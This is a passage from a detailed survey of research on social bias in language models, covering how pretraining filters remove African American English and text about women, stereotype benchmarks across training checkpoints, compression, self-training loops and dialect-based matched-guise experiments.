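Deas and colleagues measured the share of African American English in 12 open corpora. It was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which was only lightly filtered. It was 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, or 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, so this one filter seems to have cut the share to about a thirtieth of its level in FineWeb. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on it and reports that the educational threshold removed about 92% of the original collection. Such a filter presumably discards most informal writing in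 any dialect, but this one kept far less African American English than a proportional cut would have.

All these counts come from the classifier trained on tweets, which makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts from C4. The judges found features of African American English in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and one was a text in Hawaiian Creole. The true share may therefore be less than half the published share, unless the classifier also misses many texts in the dialect, which nobody has counted.

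The mistakes also affect the 42% removal rate, which was measured on a mixture of African American English, song lyrics and spam. A second program, which detects grammatical features, gives some independent support for the finding that the blocklist removes African American English. All 17 features it looks for became rarer after filtering. The dropped "is" in "he running" was the most common feature before filtering but not after.

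The text that remains in the corpus often misrepresents the dialect. The judges thought that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect probably did not come from a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to come from a human at all. Some were advertisements in which a company imitated Black speech. About 12% of the documents the classifier selected shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. The judges also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other no more often than chance.

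Nayeem and Rafiei built a detector for American and British English that labeled 93% of 1,500 news passages correctly, and applied it to six pretraining corpora. Between 72% and 80% of the text leaned American. In 21 public data sets for post-training, American forms made up 76% of the 28.9 million uses of words and spellings that differ between the two varieties. The share was 81% in the data for preference tuning, reward models and safety, so these later stages do not correct the imbalance. A 76% share might suit a product for Americans but would be much less suitable for one used in Indian schools.

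### What quality filters reward

Unlike a blocklist, which looks for forbidden words, a quality filter scores a whole page. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia is typically written in formal English.

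This test compared average scores, so it gives no removal rates. The pages in African American English were also about a third shorter, and length may explain part of the gap. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that eight of the nine model-based filters it studied gave longer pages higher scores.

Lucy and colleagues used what website owners write about themselves rather than guessing at dialect. They collected "about" pages from 10.3 million websites, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location, and paired each about page with another page from the same site. They applied ten quality and language filters to the paired pages. Because developers set different cutoffs, the researchers simulated both dropping roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth.

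A copy of GPT-3's quality filter, at the first cutoff, dropped 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. At the second cutoff, it kept 37% of pages by game developers and 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in low-prestige occupations generally fared slightly worse. Individuals' pages did better than organizations' under nearly every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. They also cite earlier research on high school newspapers, which found that GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. They found no significant link between filter scores and countries' national income.

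Language filters had a clearer geographical pattern. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Pages from Asia got the lowest English scores even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many local names that the filter misclassified as foreign words. Language filters may remove more English pages than the study found, because it included only pages that an earlier filter had accepted as English. The study did not examine race or gender, which few website owners state.

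These filters' scores depended on both their examples of good text and their algorithm. Four of the quality classifiers used the same algorithm and differed only in their examples. The one trained on pages popular on Reddit gave high scores to software sites, while the one trained on Wikipedia gave higher scores to research, film and music. A fifth filter was also trained on Wikipedia but used a different algorithm, and its ranking of topics agreed only loosely with that of the Wikipedia classifier (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement).

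Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three "educational quality" filters, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu, all gave the rewritten pages higher scores. Between 5% and 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance, and the average score rose in each of 26 subject areas. The figures are approximate because automatic rewriting can accidentally alter content, but the scores clearly depend on writing style as well as educational value.

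The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which filters training text, learned to imitate the scores that an earlier language model, Meta's Llama 3, gave 450,000 pages for educational value. Any mistakes in those scores therefore affect which text newer models are trained on.

### Harm filters and the people they remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested whether filters against abuse and pornography remove many pages about the people whom abusers target. They used five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They linked the names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people and found about 128,000 mentions per sample. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions that disappeared. The table combines their figures for Western and post-colonial origins and adds the share of women among the remaining mentions.

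| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| C4 blocklist | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier with Wikipedia as its model | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier with pages popular on Reddit as its model | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

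Stranisci and Hardmeier stress, correctly, that the harm filters remove text about women more often than text about men, but these filters remove so little that they barely change the corpus. The quality filters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. Before any filtering, men outnumbered women by almost four to one. The study's database covers only people notable enough to have an entry, so the study cannot show what happens to text about anyone else.

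Some of the loss was probably intended. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed pornographic actors, although that was not one of the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Removing pornography may be sensible, but it changes which women appear in a model's training text.

The quality filters did little to remove abuse, and they kept sentences that the harm filters had flagged at a higher rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept more than 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the Reddit-based classifier kept 69% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. A developer who relies on a quality filter alone may therefore end up with a corpus in which abuse is more concentrated. The harm filters also gave inconsistent results. Another toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

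Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the audit to *guardrails*, models that check a finished assistant's inputs and outputs and block what they rate unsafe. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project, on sentences that mention gender or regional origin. If filters remove text about certain groups before training and guardrails block text about the same groups when the assistant answers, the effects would compound.

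The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's guardrail, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%, and for Meta's, 38.1% and 21.5%. One list of slurs, however, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Meta's guardrail flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, compared with about 26% for other regions.

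The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist therefore flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that sample, not of all writing about them. The guardrails' rates have the same limitation. Two of the three guardrails agreed moderately with the blocklist, so a group whose sentences entered the sample because of sexual words would also have high flag rates from the guardrails. The audit gives good reason to suspect compounding, but a proper test would need flag rates for all sentences about each group.

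Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One filter had flagged a medical sentence about how to examine a wart. But the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. Two students are also too few to represent the people the sentences describe.

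### The case for filtering

Developers filter because the raw web is full of spam, pornography and abuse, and a model trained on more of it has more examples to imitate. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applies two toxicity classifiers for this reason, even to its corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. C4's blocklist was partly effective, since the native speakers who judged texts for Deas and colleagues found stereotypes and unsuitable content more often in the unfiltered version than in the filtered one. According to earlier research cited by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, toxicity filtering also makes models produce less unsafe text but somewhat reduces their general performance.

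More text about a group does not always benefit that group. Half of the apparent African American English in C4 probably came from imitators or machines, so a developer who switched off the filters would add caricature along with genuine speech. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather keep their work out of training data.

These benefits do not require a word list, which treats a medical page and a pornographic one alike. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for this reason. A classifier can take context into account, but the Dolma classifier still removed mentions of women almost three times as often as mentions of men. Deas and colleagues suggest choosing sources deliberately and involving speakers of African American English. In their tests, 11 of 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect than to tweets or lyrics.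 Such transcripts are rare online, so even a filter that accepted all of them would keep few.

### A filter is both method and data

The scarcity of African American English in C4 is a data bias for anyone who downloads the dataset, but part of it is also a method bias because it results from the choice of blocklist.

Filters also weaken the previous section's argument that a method which treats groups alike cannot determine which group a model insults, because a blocklist does not treat dialects alike. If someone swapped African American English and Standard American English throughout the web and ran the same list again, it would still remove more of the text in African American English. That dialect's words are on the list, so the direction of the skew comes from the filter. The source of a skew is harder to identify with a quality classifier, because the classifier learned to judge quality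 from examples that somebody selected, and those examples are themselves data.

Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the training text from those of the filters when developers keep their filters secret. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention filtering harmful pretraining text. Audits therefore cover mainly open corpora, and commercial corpora may differ.

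### From a skewed corpus to a biased output

An audit cannot show that a skew in the corpus caused a particular output, though Dodge and colleagues came close to doing so. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. C4 had a similar skew, with positive words making up 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish," compared with 65.7% for "Arab."

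The match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA had also been fine-tuned on other data, which could have created or strengthened the preference. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, so a researcher could train the same model on text with a smaller gap and ask the questions again. If the preference shrank, the text would be at least part of the cause.

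## Training experiments: when stereotypes appear and what changes them

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test these copies in sequence to see when a stereotype appears. A few developers also release sets of models that differ in only one respect, such as the training text, so that others can see the effect of that difference.

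In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of release and tested more than 780 checkpoints. They followed the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Olmo 2 from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant, and the older Pythia 1B through pretraining. They also compared ten models that differed only in their random seed and 25 that differed only in their training text.

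### How the benchmarks score a pair of sentences

A half-trained model cannot hold a conversation, so Yahia and colleagues mainly measured which of two sentences a model gives a higher probability, using two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The English version of CrowS-Pairs they used has 1,677 pairs. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype ("Old people can't learn new tricks") and the other contradicts it, in this case by saying the same of young people. In the 2,106 StereoSet items they used, the two sentences have the same subject and differ in one word, for example calling the people of Italy either "lazy" or "diligent". StereoSet adds a meaningless third version to check that the model gives meaningful sentences a higher probability.

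For a stereotyped sentence $s_i$ and its counterpart $a_i$, the score over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\log P(s_i)}{\text{bytes}(s_i)} > \frac{\log P(a_i)}{\text{bytes}(a_i)}\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the model prefers the stereotype and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters, keeps the longer sentence from being penalized for its length. A score of 60% means the model preferred the stereotype in 60% of the pairs. It doesn't show how strong the preferences were, because slight and strong preferences count equally.

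A score of 50% is meant to indicate no overall preference, but a model can score above or below it without having learned any stereotypes. Before any training, Olmo 2 1B scored 46.1% overall, 56.9% on gender and 20.7% on religion. Its parameters were random, which makes every token about equally probable, so these scores probably reflect how many tokens the tokenizer needs for each word. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had roughly doubled to 43.2%, which a reader who took 50% as neutral would mistake for a slight lean against religious stereotypes. Changes between checkpoints are therefore easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

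It is also unclear what some items measure. In one StereoSet item, the stereotype is that a chess player is Asian and the alternative is that the player is Hispanic. A model could prefer the first sentence because of a prejudice or because its training text covers more Asian players, and the benchmark has no stated norm for distinguishing these explanations. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research showing that bias scores depend on each benchmark's design, which makes results from different benchmarks hard to compare.

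### Stereotypes appear early

The CrowS-Pairs scores of Olmo 2 1B changed as follows during training. Mid-training is a shorter stage of further text prediction between pretraining and post-training.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Race | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 52.6% | 56.9% | 38.4% |
| 7% of pretraining | 58.1% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 50.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
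| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 53.2% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 59.1% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 56.5% |
| After preference tuning (DPO) | 59.9% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Released assistant, after reinforcement learning | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 57.9% |

Yahia and colleagues treat the period when the score rises most steeply as the time when a model acquires bias. For this model, that was the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. By step 10,000, about 0.5% of the way through, the score had already moved nearly two-thirds of the way from its first pretraining value to its last. The other models also acquired their bias early, at about the time their scores on general language tests began to level off.

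That timing fits Resnik's argument that a model picks up stereotypes because they help it predict text. It is weak evidence on its own, because almost anything a model learns early will rise together with its language ability. Yahia and colleagues therefore also checked whether the training text predicts *which* stereotypes a model prefers. For a subject $u$ and a describing word $v$, they calculated the pointwise mutual information

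$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

where $P(u,v)$ reflects how often $v$ occurs within 40 words of $u$. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 1. If "diligent" appears there exactly as often as chance would predict, its PMI is 0, and the text favors the stereotype by 1.

They calculated this difference for each pair in samples of the models' training text, about 21 billion tokens for Pythia. The more strongly the text favored the stereotype in a pair, the more strongly the model tended to favor it too, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, significant from step 2,000 onward in both Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and fairly stable after its early rise.

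This links the models' preferences to the text more closely than the audits in the previous section could. It is still a correlation, because nobody changed the text to see whether the preferences would change too. The measure is also crude, since a sentence denying that Italians are lazy raises the count as much as one asserting it.

Post-training hardly changed Olmo 2 1B's overall score. The model preferred the stereotype in 1,002 of the 1,677 pairs just before post-training and in 1,001 after it. The score for nationality rose by 4.6 points and the score for race fell by 3.7, but these are net changes of only 10 and 19 pairs, so they may be noise.

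### The same text with different seeds

Yahia and colleagues tested whether the training text alone determines a model's stereotypes by comparing ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters, trained on the same text with different seeds. The seed, a number that controls a program's random choices, set each model's initial parameters and the order of its training text.

The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied little, from 48.8% to 52.8%, but the score for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. Chance alone caused this difference of more than 19 points.

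That gap is weak evidence of a real difference in bias, because the category has only 72 pairs. The lowest-scoring model preferred the stereotype in 33 of them and the highest-scoring in 47. Their 95% confidence intervals, about 35% to 57% and about 54% to 75%, overlap slightly. On a test this short, the scores of ten equally biased models whose answers varied independently would typically span about 18 points. On gender, which has 320 pairs, the scores of the ten seeds spanned only 4.4 points. The experiment shows that chance affects a model's answers to individual pairs, but not that it makes one model much more prejudiced about appearance than another.

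### Different text with the same method

The reverse experiment keeps the training method the same and changes the text. The 25 models in this set, called DataDecide, each have about a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Their *recipes* differ in which web corpora they use and how they mix and filter them.

Three results suggest that more biased training text doesn't always make a more biased model. A quality filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus (Falcon+CC) and lowered it for another (DCLM-Baseline). On StereoSet, a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma 1.7 scored higher than either corpus alone. The table gives these results with 95% confidence intervals, along with a fourth comparison that used a stricter filter.

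| Change to the training text | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | CrowS-Pairs | 56.05% (53.67–58.41) | 59.75% (57.38–62.07) |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality | CrowS-Pairs | 59.15% (56.78–61.48) | 57.30% (54.92–59.65) |
| From Dolma 1.7 to the mixture | StereoSet | 60.97% (58.89–63.05) | 63.49% (61.43–65.54) |
| From DCLM-Baseline to the mixture | StereoSet | 61.92% (59.85–63.99) | 63.49% (61.43–65.54) |
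| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | CrowS-Pairs | 59.15% (56.78–61.48) | 52.00% (49.60–54.38) |

The intervals in the first four rows overlap. Overlap does not prove that two models are equally biased, especially when both answered the same questions, but other evidence also suggests that the differences are noise. Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed per recipe. In the seed experiment, the overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so two models with the same recipe would often differ by about 1.7 points, nearly as much as the filter's effect on DCLM-Baseline. The filter raised the StereoSet score in both corpora, so the two benchmarks give conflicting results for DCLM-Baseline. On CrowS-Pairs, the 75% mixture scored 58.6%, between the scores for the two datasets it combines.

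In the last row, by contrast, keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by more than 7 points. This drop is about four times the typical difference between two seeds, and the intervals do not overlap. The choice of filter can therefore change the stereotypes a model learns, at least on this benchmark. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points, which could be noise.

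This filter may be unfair to some groups even when it produces a low score. Its classifier was used to build FineWeb-Edu, in which Deas and colleagues found almost no African American English. A developer who used it to reduce stereotypes might also remove much of what the stereotyped groups write. Educational text does not guarantee a low score either, since the model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored 57.2%.

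All 25 models scored above 50% on both benchmarks, so switching from one large English corpus to another may reduce the measured stereotypes somewhat but does not eliminate them. None of the recipes used text that describes groups evenly, which would be a more informative test. The closest any recipe came to removing a suspected source of prejudice was leaving Reddit out of Dolma 1.7. This moved the gender scores toward 50% on both benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

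### Looking inside the model

A model's stereotype score might stay the same after post-training even if the model now produces the stereotype in a different way. To find out whether this happens, Yahia and colleagues used *activation patching* on Olmo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, each before and after post-training.

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching tests which of these numbers matter. The researchers first run the model normally and measure how strongly it prefers "lazy" to "diligent" in the sentence about Italy. They then add random noise to the model's representation of "Italy," which makes it harder for the model to tell whom the sentence is about, and the preference usually shrinks. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but put back the original activations at a single place. If the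 preference returns, that place carries information the stereotype depends on. They calculate the share that returns as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{normal}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where $L$ is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped sentence.

For gender bias in Olmo 2 1B before post-training, $L$ was 0.241 in the normal run and 0.096 lower in the noisy run. Restoring the subject's activations in the first layer recovered 70% of that drop. After post-training, the same step recovered 69%. Across layers, models and types of bias, the recovery rates before and after post-training never differed by more than 17 percentage points.

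The researchers also transplanted clean activations from the pretrained model into the assistant, and vice versa. At the subject in the first layer, the transplants worked as well as the model's own activations, to within 0.024. The assistant therefore still seems to use the pretrained model's representation of the group. This is not very surprising, because post-training had barely changed the parameters. The typical similarity between corresponding parts of the two models was 0.995 for Olmo and 0.9999 for Qwen, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

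Some of the preference that the benchmark measures probably has nothing to do with the group. Adding noise to the subject removed only 40% of Olmo's gender preference, and between 29% and 85% of the preference across all the pretrained models and types of bias. Some of the preference may have remained because the noise was too weak to hide the subject completely. But a model may also prefer "lazy" to "diligent" in any sentence simply because "lazy" is more common.

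Second, $L$, which measures the strength of a preference, changed more than the count did. Of nine comparisons before and after post-training, three had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and all three were increases. Olmo's preference for stereotypes grew by 8% for gender and 14% for professions, and Qwen's grew by 10% for professions. Preferences for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three models, but the confidence intervals included zero. Post-training therefore left the stereotypes in place and in a few cases made them somewhat stronger, which is a mild form of compounding.

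### What preference tuning can add

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that stereotypes appear early. None of their models had more than 13 billion parameters, and those in the patching experiments had fewer than 2 billion. Their main tests also compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made sentences, without having it write anything, so an assistant that had learned to decline prejudiced requests could still get the same score as before.

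The experiment included BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a janitor and a scientist discuss their careers, and the question is which of them failed classes in high school. Unless the text reveals the answer, the correct choice is that nobody can tell. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller versions of Olmo 2 tended to pick particular answer letters even after post-training, which pushed their bias scores towards zero for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how post-training changes what a model writes.

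Another experiment shows that preference tuning can add a strong preference that the pretrained model lacked. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models an unfinished message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model must do a harmless task or a harmful one. The message breaks off just before the result. A model that only predicts text should give heads and tails equal probability. Nguyen used 400 versions of the message, switching the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out.

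Pretrained models treated the coin as roughly fair, but many assistants did not. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%. To find the stage at which this preference for the harmless outcome appeared, Nguyen used the published checkpoints of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistants. In the Instruct version, the preference was absent after fine-tuning on examples and rose sharply at DPO. It never appeared in the Think version, which went through the same sequence of stages.

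The two versions used different preference data. For Instruct, the pairs compared chat responses, so they rewarded good conduct in an assistant. For Think, the pairs compared a stronger and a weaker model's work on reasoning tasks. The same algorithm seems to have produced a preference in only one of them because the data ranked different things. Nguyen's explanation is plausible, but the versions also differed in other ways, such as their earlier fine-tuning, and nobody has yet swapped the preference data between them.

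Nguyen's test doesn't measure stereotypes, but like the Olmo 2 tests, it relies on next-token probabilities, so such tests can detect the effect of post-training when it is large enough. In Nguyen's test, the effect grew with model size within most model families, so a study of models with 1 billion parameters could miss it. Post-training may have left Olmo 2's stereotypes unchanged because few of the preference pairs dealt with stereotypes, rather than because it comes too late to change them. Testing this would require preference data that consistently ranks stereotyped answers lower, or higher, and measuring stereotypes before and after training on it.

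### Compression

*Quantization*, a popular form of compression, stores each parameter in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. The training text and reward stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the rounding.

Hua and colleagues compressed ten assistants of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in five ways, and compared 5.1 million answers across 13 bias benchmarks. The overall bias scores mostly stayed about the same. After correction for the large number of tests, 11.4% of the changes were statistically significant, and these went in both directions about equally often.

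On one set of conversations, 21% of the individual answers switched between biased and unbiased after compression, even though the overall score did not change significantly. The switches happened mainly where the model had been undecided. On most benchmarks, compression changed a model's choice 10% to 20% of the time when it was very unsure between the available answers, compared with less than 2% when it was confident. Rounding adds a small error to each answer's log-odds, which is enough to reverse a choice that was close to even. The classifier that judged written answers reported too many changes on some benchmarks, so the rates for those benchmarks may be too high.

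Compression can change how often a model gives biased answers about one group even when the average change is small. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people became 10.3% less common and biased answers about men 7% more common. Across all the models together, these changes were only −1.1% and +1.6%. The direction and size of the changes could not be predicted from one model family to another, and larger models were no safer. The number of bits mattered much more. Compression to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall scores, while the four 4-bit methods changed between 9% and 13%.

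Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the direction in which compression changed bias depended on the type of test. They compressed four models in seven ways, including a drastic reduction to 3 bits. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure for Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the stereotyped sentence (50% is neutral) | 73.4% | 66.7% |
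| Bias score on BBQ questions without enough information (0 is neutral) | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Toxic continuations when asked for toxic text about a group | 88.9% | 52.4% |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 63.1% | 42.6% |

The compressed model scored as less biased on the sentence test but gave more biased answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that compressed models gave lower probabilities to both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, and concluded that the models had become less certain rather than less prejudiced. This is a serious problem for any study that relies on sentence probabilities alone, including most of the work on checkpoints. The last row suggests why the answers became more stereotyped. A model that has lost much of its ability may guess because it fails to detect that a question has no answer.

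Compression can make an existing bias worse, but it does not always do so. The BBQ score of Qwen2.5 14B stayed at 2.2 even at 3 bits, and 8-bit compression usually left all the models close to their original bias levels. Mild compression mostly changes answers where the model was already nearly evenly split between the options.

### Training on text that models wrote

A model's output can become training text for the next model, because people publish what assistants write and web crawlers collect it. If the output is more skewed than the text the model learned from, each generation could pass on a larger skew than it received. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that repeated training on a model's own output reduces its variety, and that adding fresh data slows this loss but doesn't stop it.

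Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether such a loop also strengthens stereotypes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, equally divided among 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In the main version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of each real biography and generated the rest, which made up about half of the new text.

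After each round, the model read real biographies and chose the person's profession from two options. For each profession $c$, the researchers took the difference between its accuracy for men and for women, $d_c$, and combined the differences into one gap:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} d_c^2}$$

The gap grew from 13.2 percentage points after training on human text to 19.4 after five rounds. At the start, the model recognized women nurses 9 points more often than men nurses, and by the end 43 points more often. For attorneys, it recognized men more often than women, by 21 points at the start and 49 at the end. The gaps for other professions changed erratically. For fashion and art models, for example, the gap changed direction twice.

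Decoding is one possible explanation for the growth, and it doesn't require a judge or filter that prefers men. The researchers sampled the biographies at a temperature of 0.9, which divides the log-odds of each choice by 0.9. Suppose 70% of the people in some profession are men in the human text. A model that learned this share perfectly would make 72% of them men in its first round, and 81% after five rounds of learning from its own text.

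Proskurina and colleagues stress that the gap widened before the model's general abilities visibly declined. The first round supports this, because the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on a general knowledge test stayed at 42%. The later rounds support it less well, since the knowledge score had dropped to 32% by the fifth. Proskurina and colleagues also point out that the model became better at predicting its training text, but the model had generated a growing share of that text itself, which made it easier to predict.

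In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap instead rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. The fall was hardly an improvement, because the knowledge score had dropped to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve. Human text also contributed to the widening, since the first training on real biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. The experiment shows that a loop can amplify a bias, but it used one small model and one type of text, so its results cannot be used to predict how fast this would happen on the web, where human and machine text mix.

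In two further versions, the researchers restarted each round from the same early model, so only the newly written biographies carried anything over from one round to the next. The gap still reached 17.9 in one and 18.9 in the other. A developer who downloaded those biographies would find a skew in the data, although part of the skew came from how an earlier model had learned and sampled.

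## Experiments on dialect: one meaning in two varieties of English

The stereotype benchmarks in the previous section mostly name the group in question, so a developer can improve a model's score by training it to be careful when a group is named. But when someone writes "he running" instead of "he is running", readers may guess the writer's race and judge the writer by it, even though the writer has not mentioned race. Dialect experiments test whether language models make similar judgments.

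### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists study this habit in people with the *matched-guise* test, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents or dialects and say what each speaker is like. Since the message stays the same, any consistent difference in the ratings reflects an attitude to the variety. The test rests on the norm that two people who say the same thing deserve the same judgment.

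In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowd workers had translated into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its translation begins "I am so happy." The researchers put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be," and recorded the probability of "lazy," "intelligent" and other adjectives as the next word.

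For an adjective $x$, let $a_i$ be the prompt with the $i$-th tweet and $s_i$ the prompt with its translation. The association score over $n$ pairs is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after every tweet and 1% after every translation, its score would be 0.69. The researchers averaged the scores over several prompts, because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

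Translated pairs isolate the effect of dialect, but people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different topics. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two varieties. This version is less controlled but closer to what happens when a company screens job applicants' posts. The two versions gave similar results overall.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

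The experiment covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked American students which traits they associated with various ethnic groups. "Ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English. The same three were among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' associations were less favorable than the students' in any of the studies.

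When the prompts named African Americans directly, the models chose much more positive adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues call these associations *overt* stereotypes and the ones triggered by dialect alone *covert* stereotypes. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top overt adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant," while the top covert adjectives were all negative.

The models also matched speakers with jobs, linking African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. On average, a job was about 4.5% less probable after a text in African American English (an association score of −0.046). The difference was small but had the same direction in every model.

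In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models selected conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they selected death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These results show that dialect can affect a model's verdict, but they cannot be used to predict how large the effect would be with real evidence, because no court would decide a case this way.

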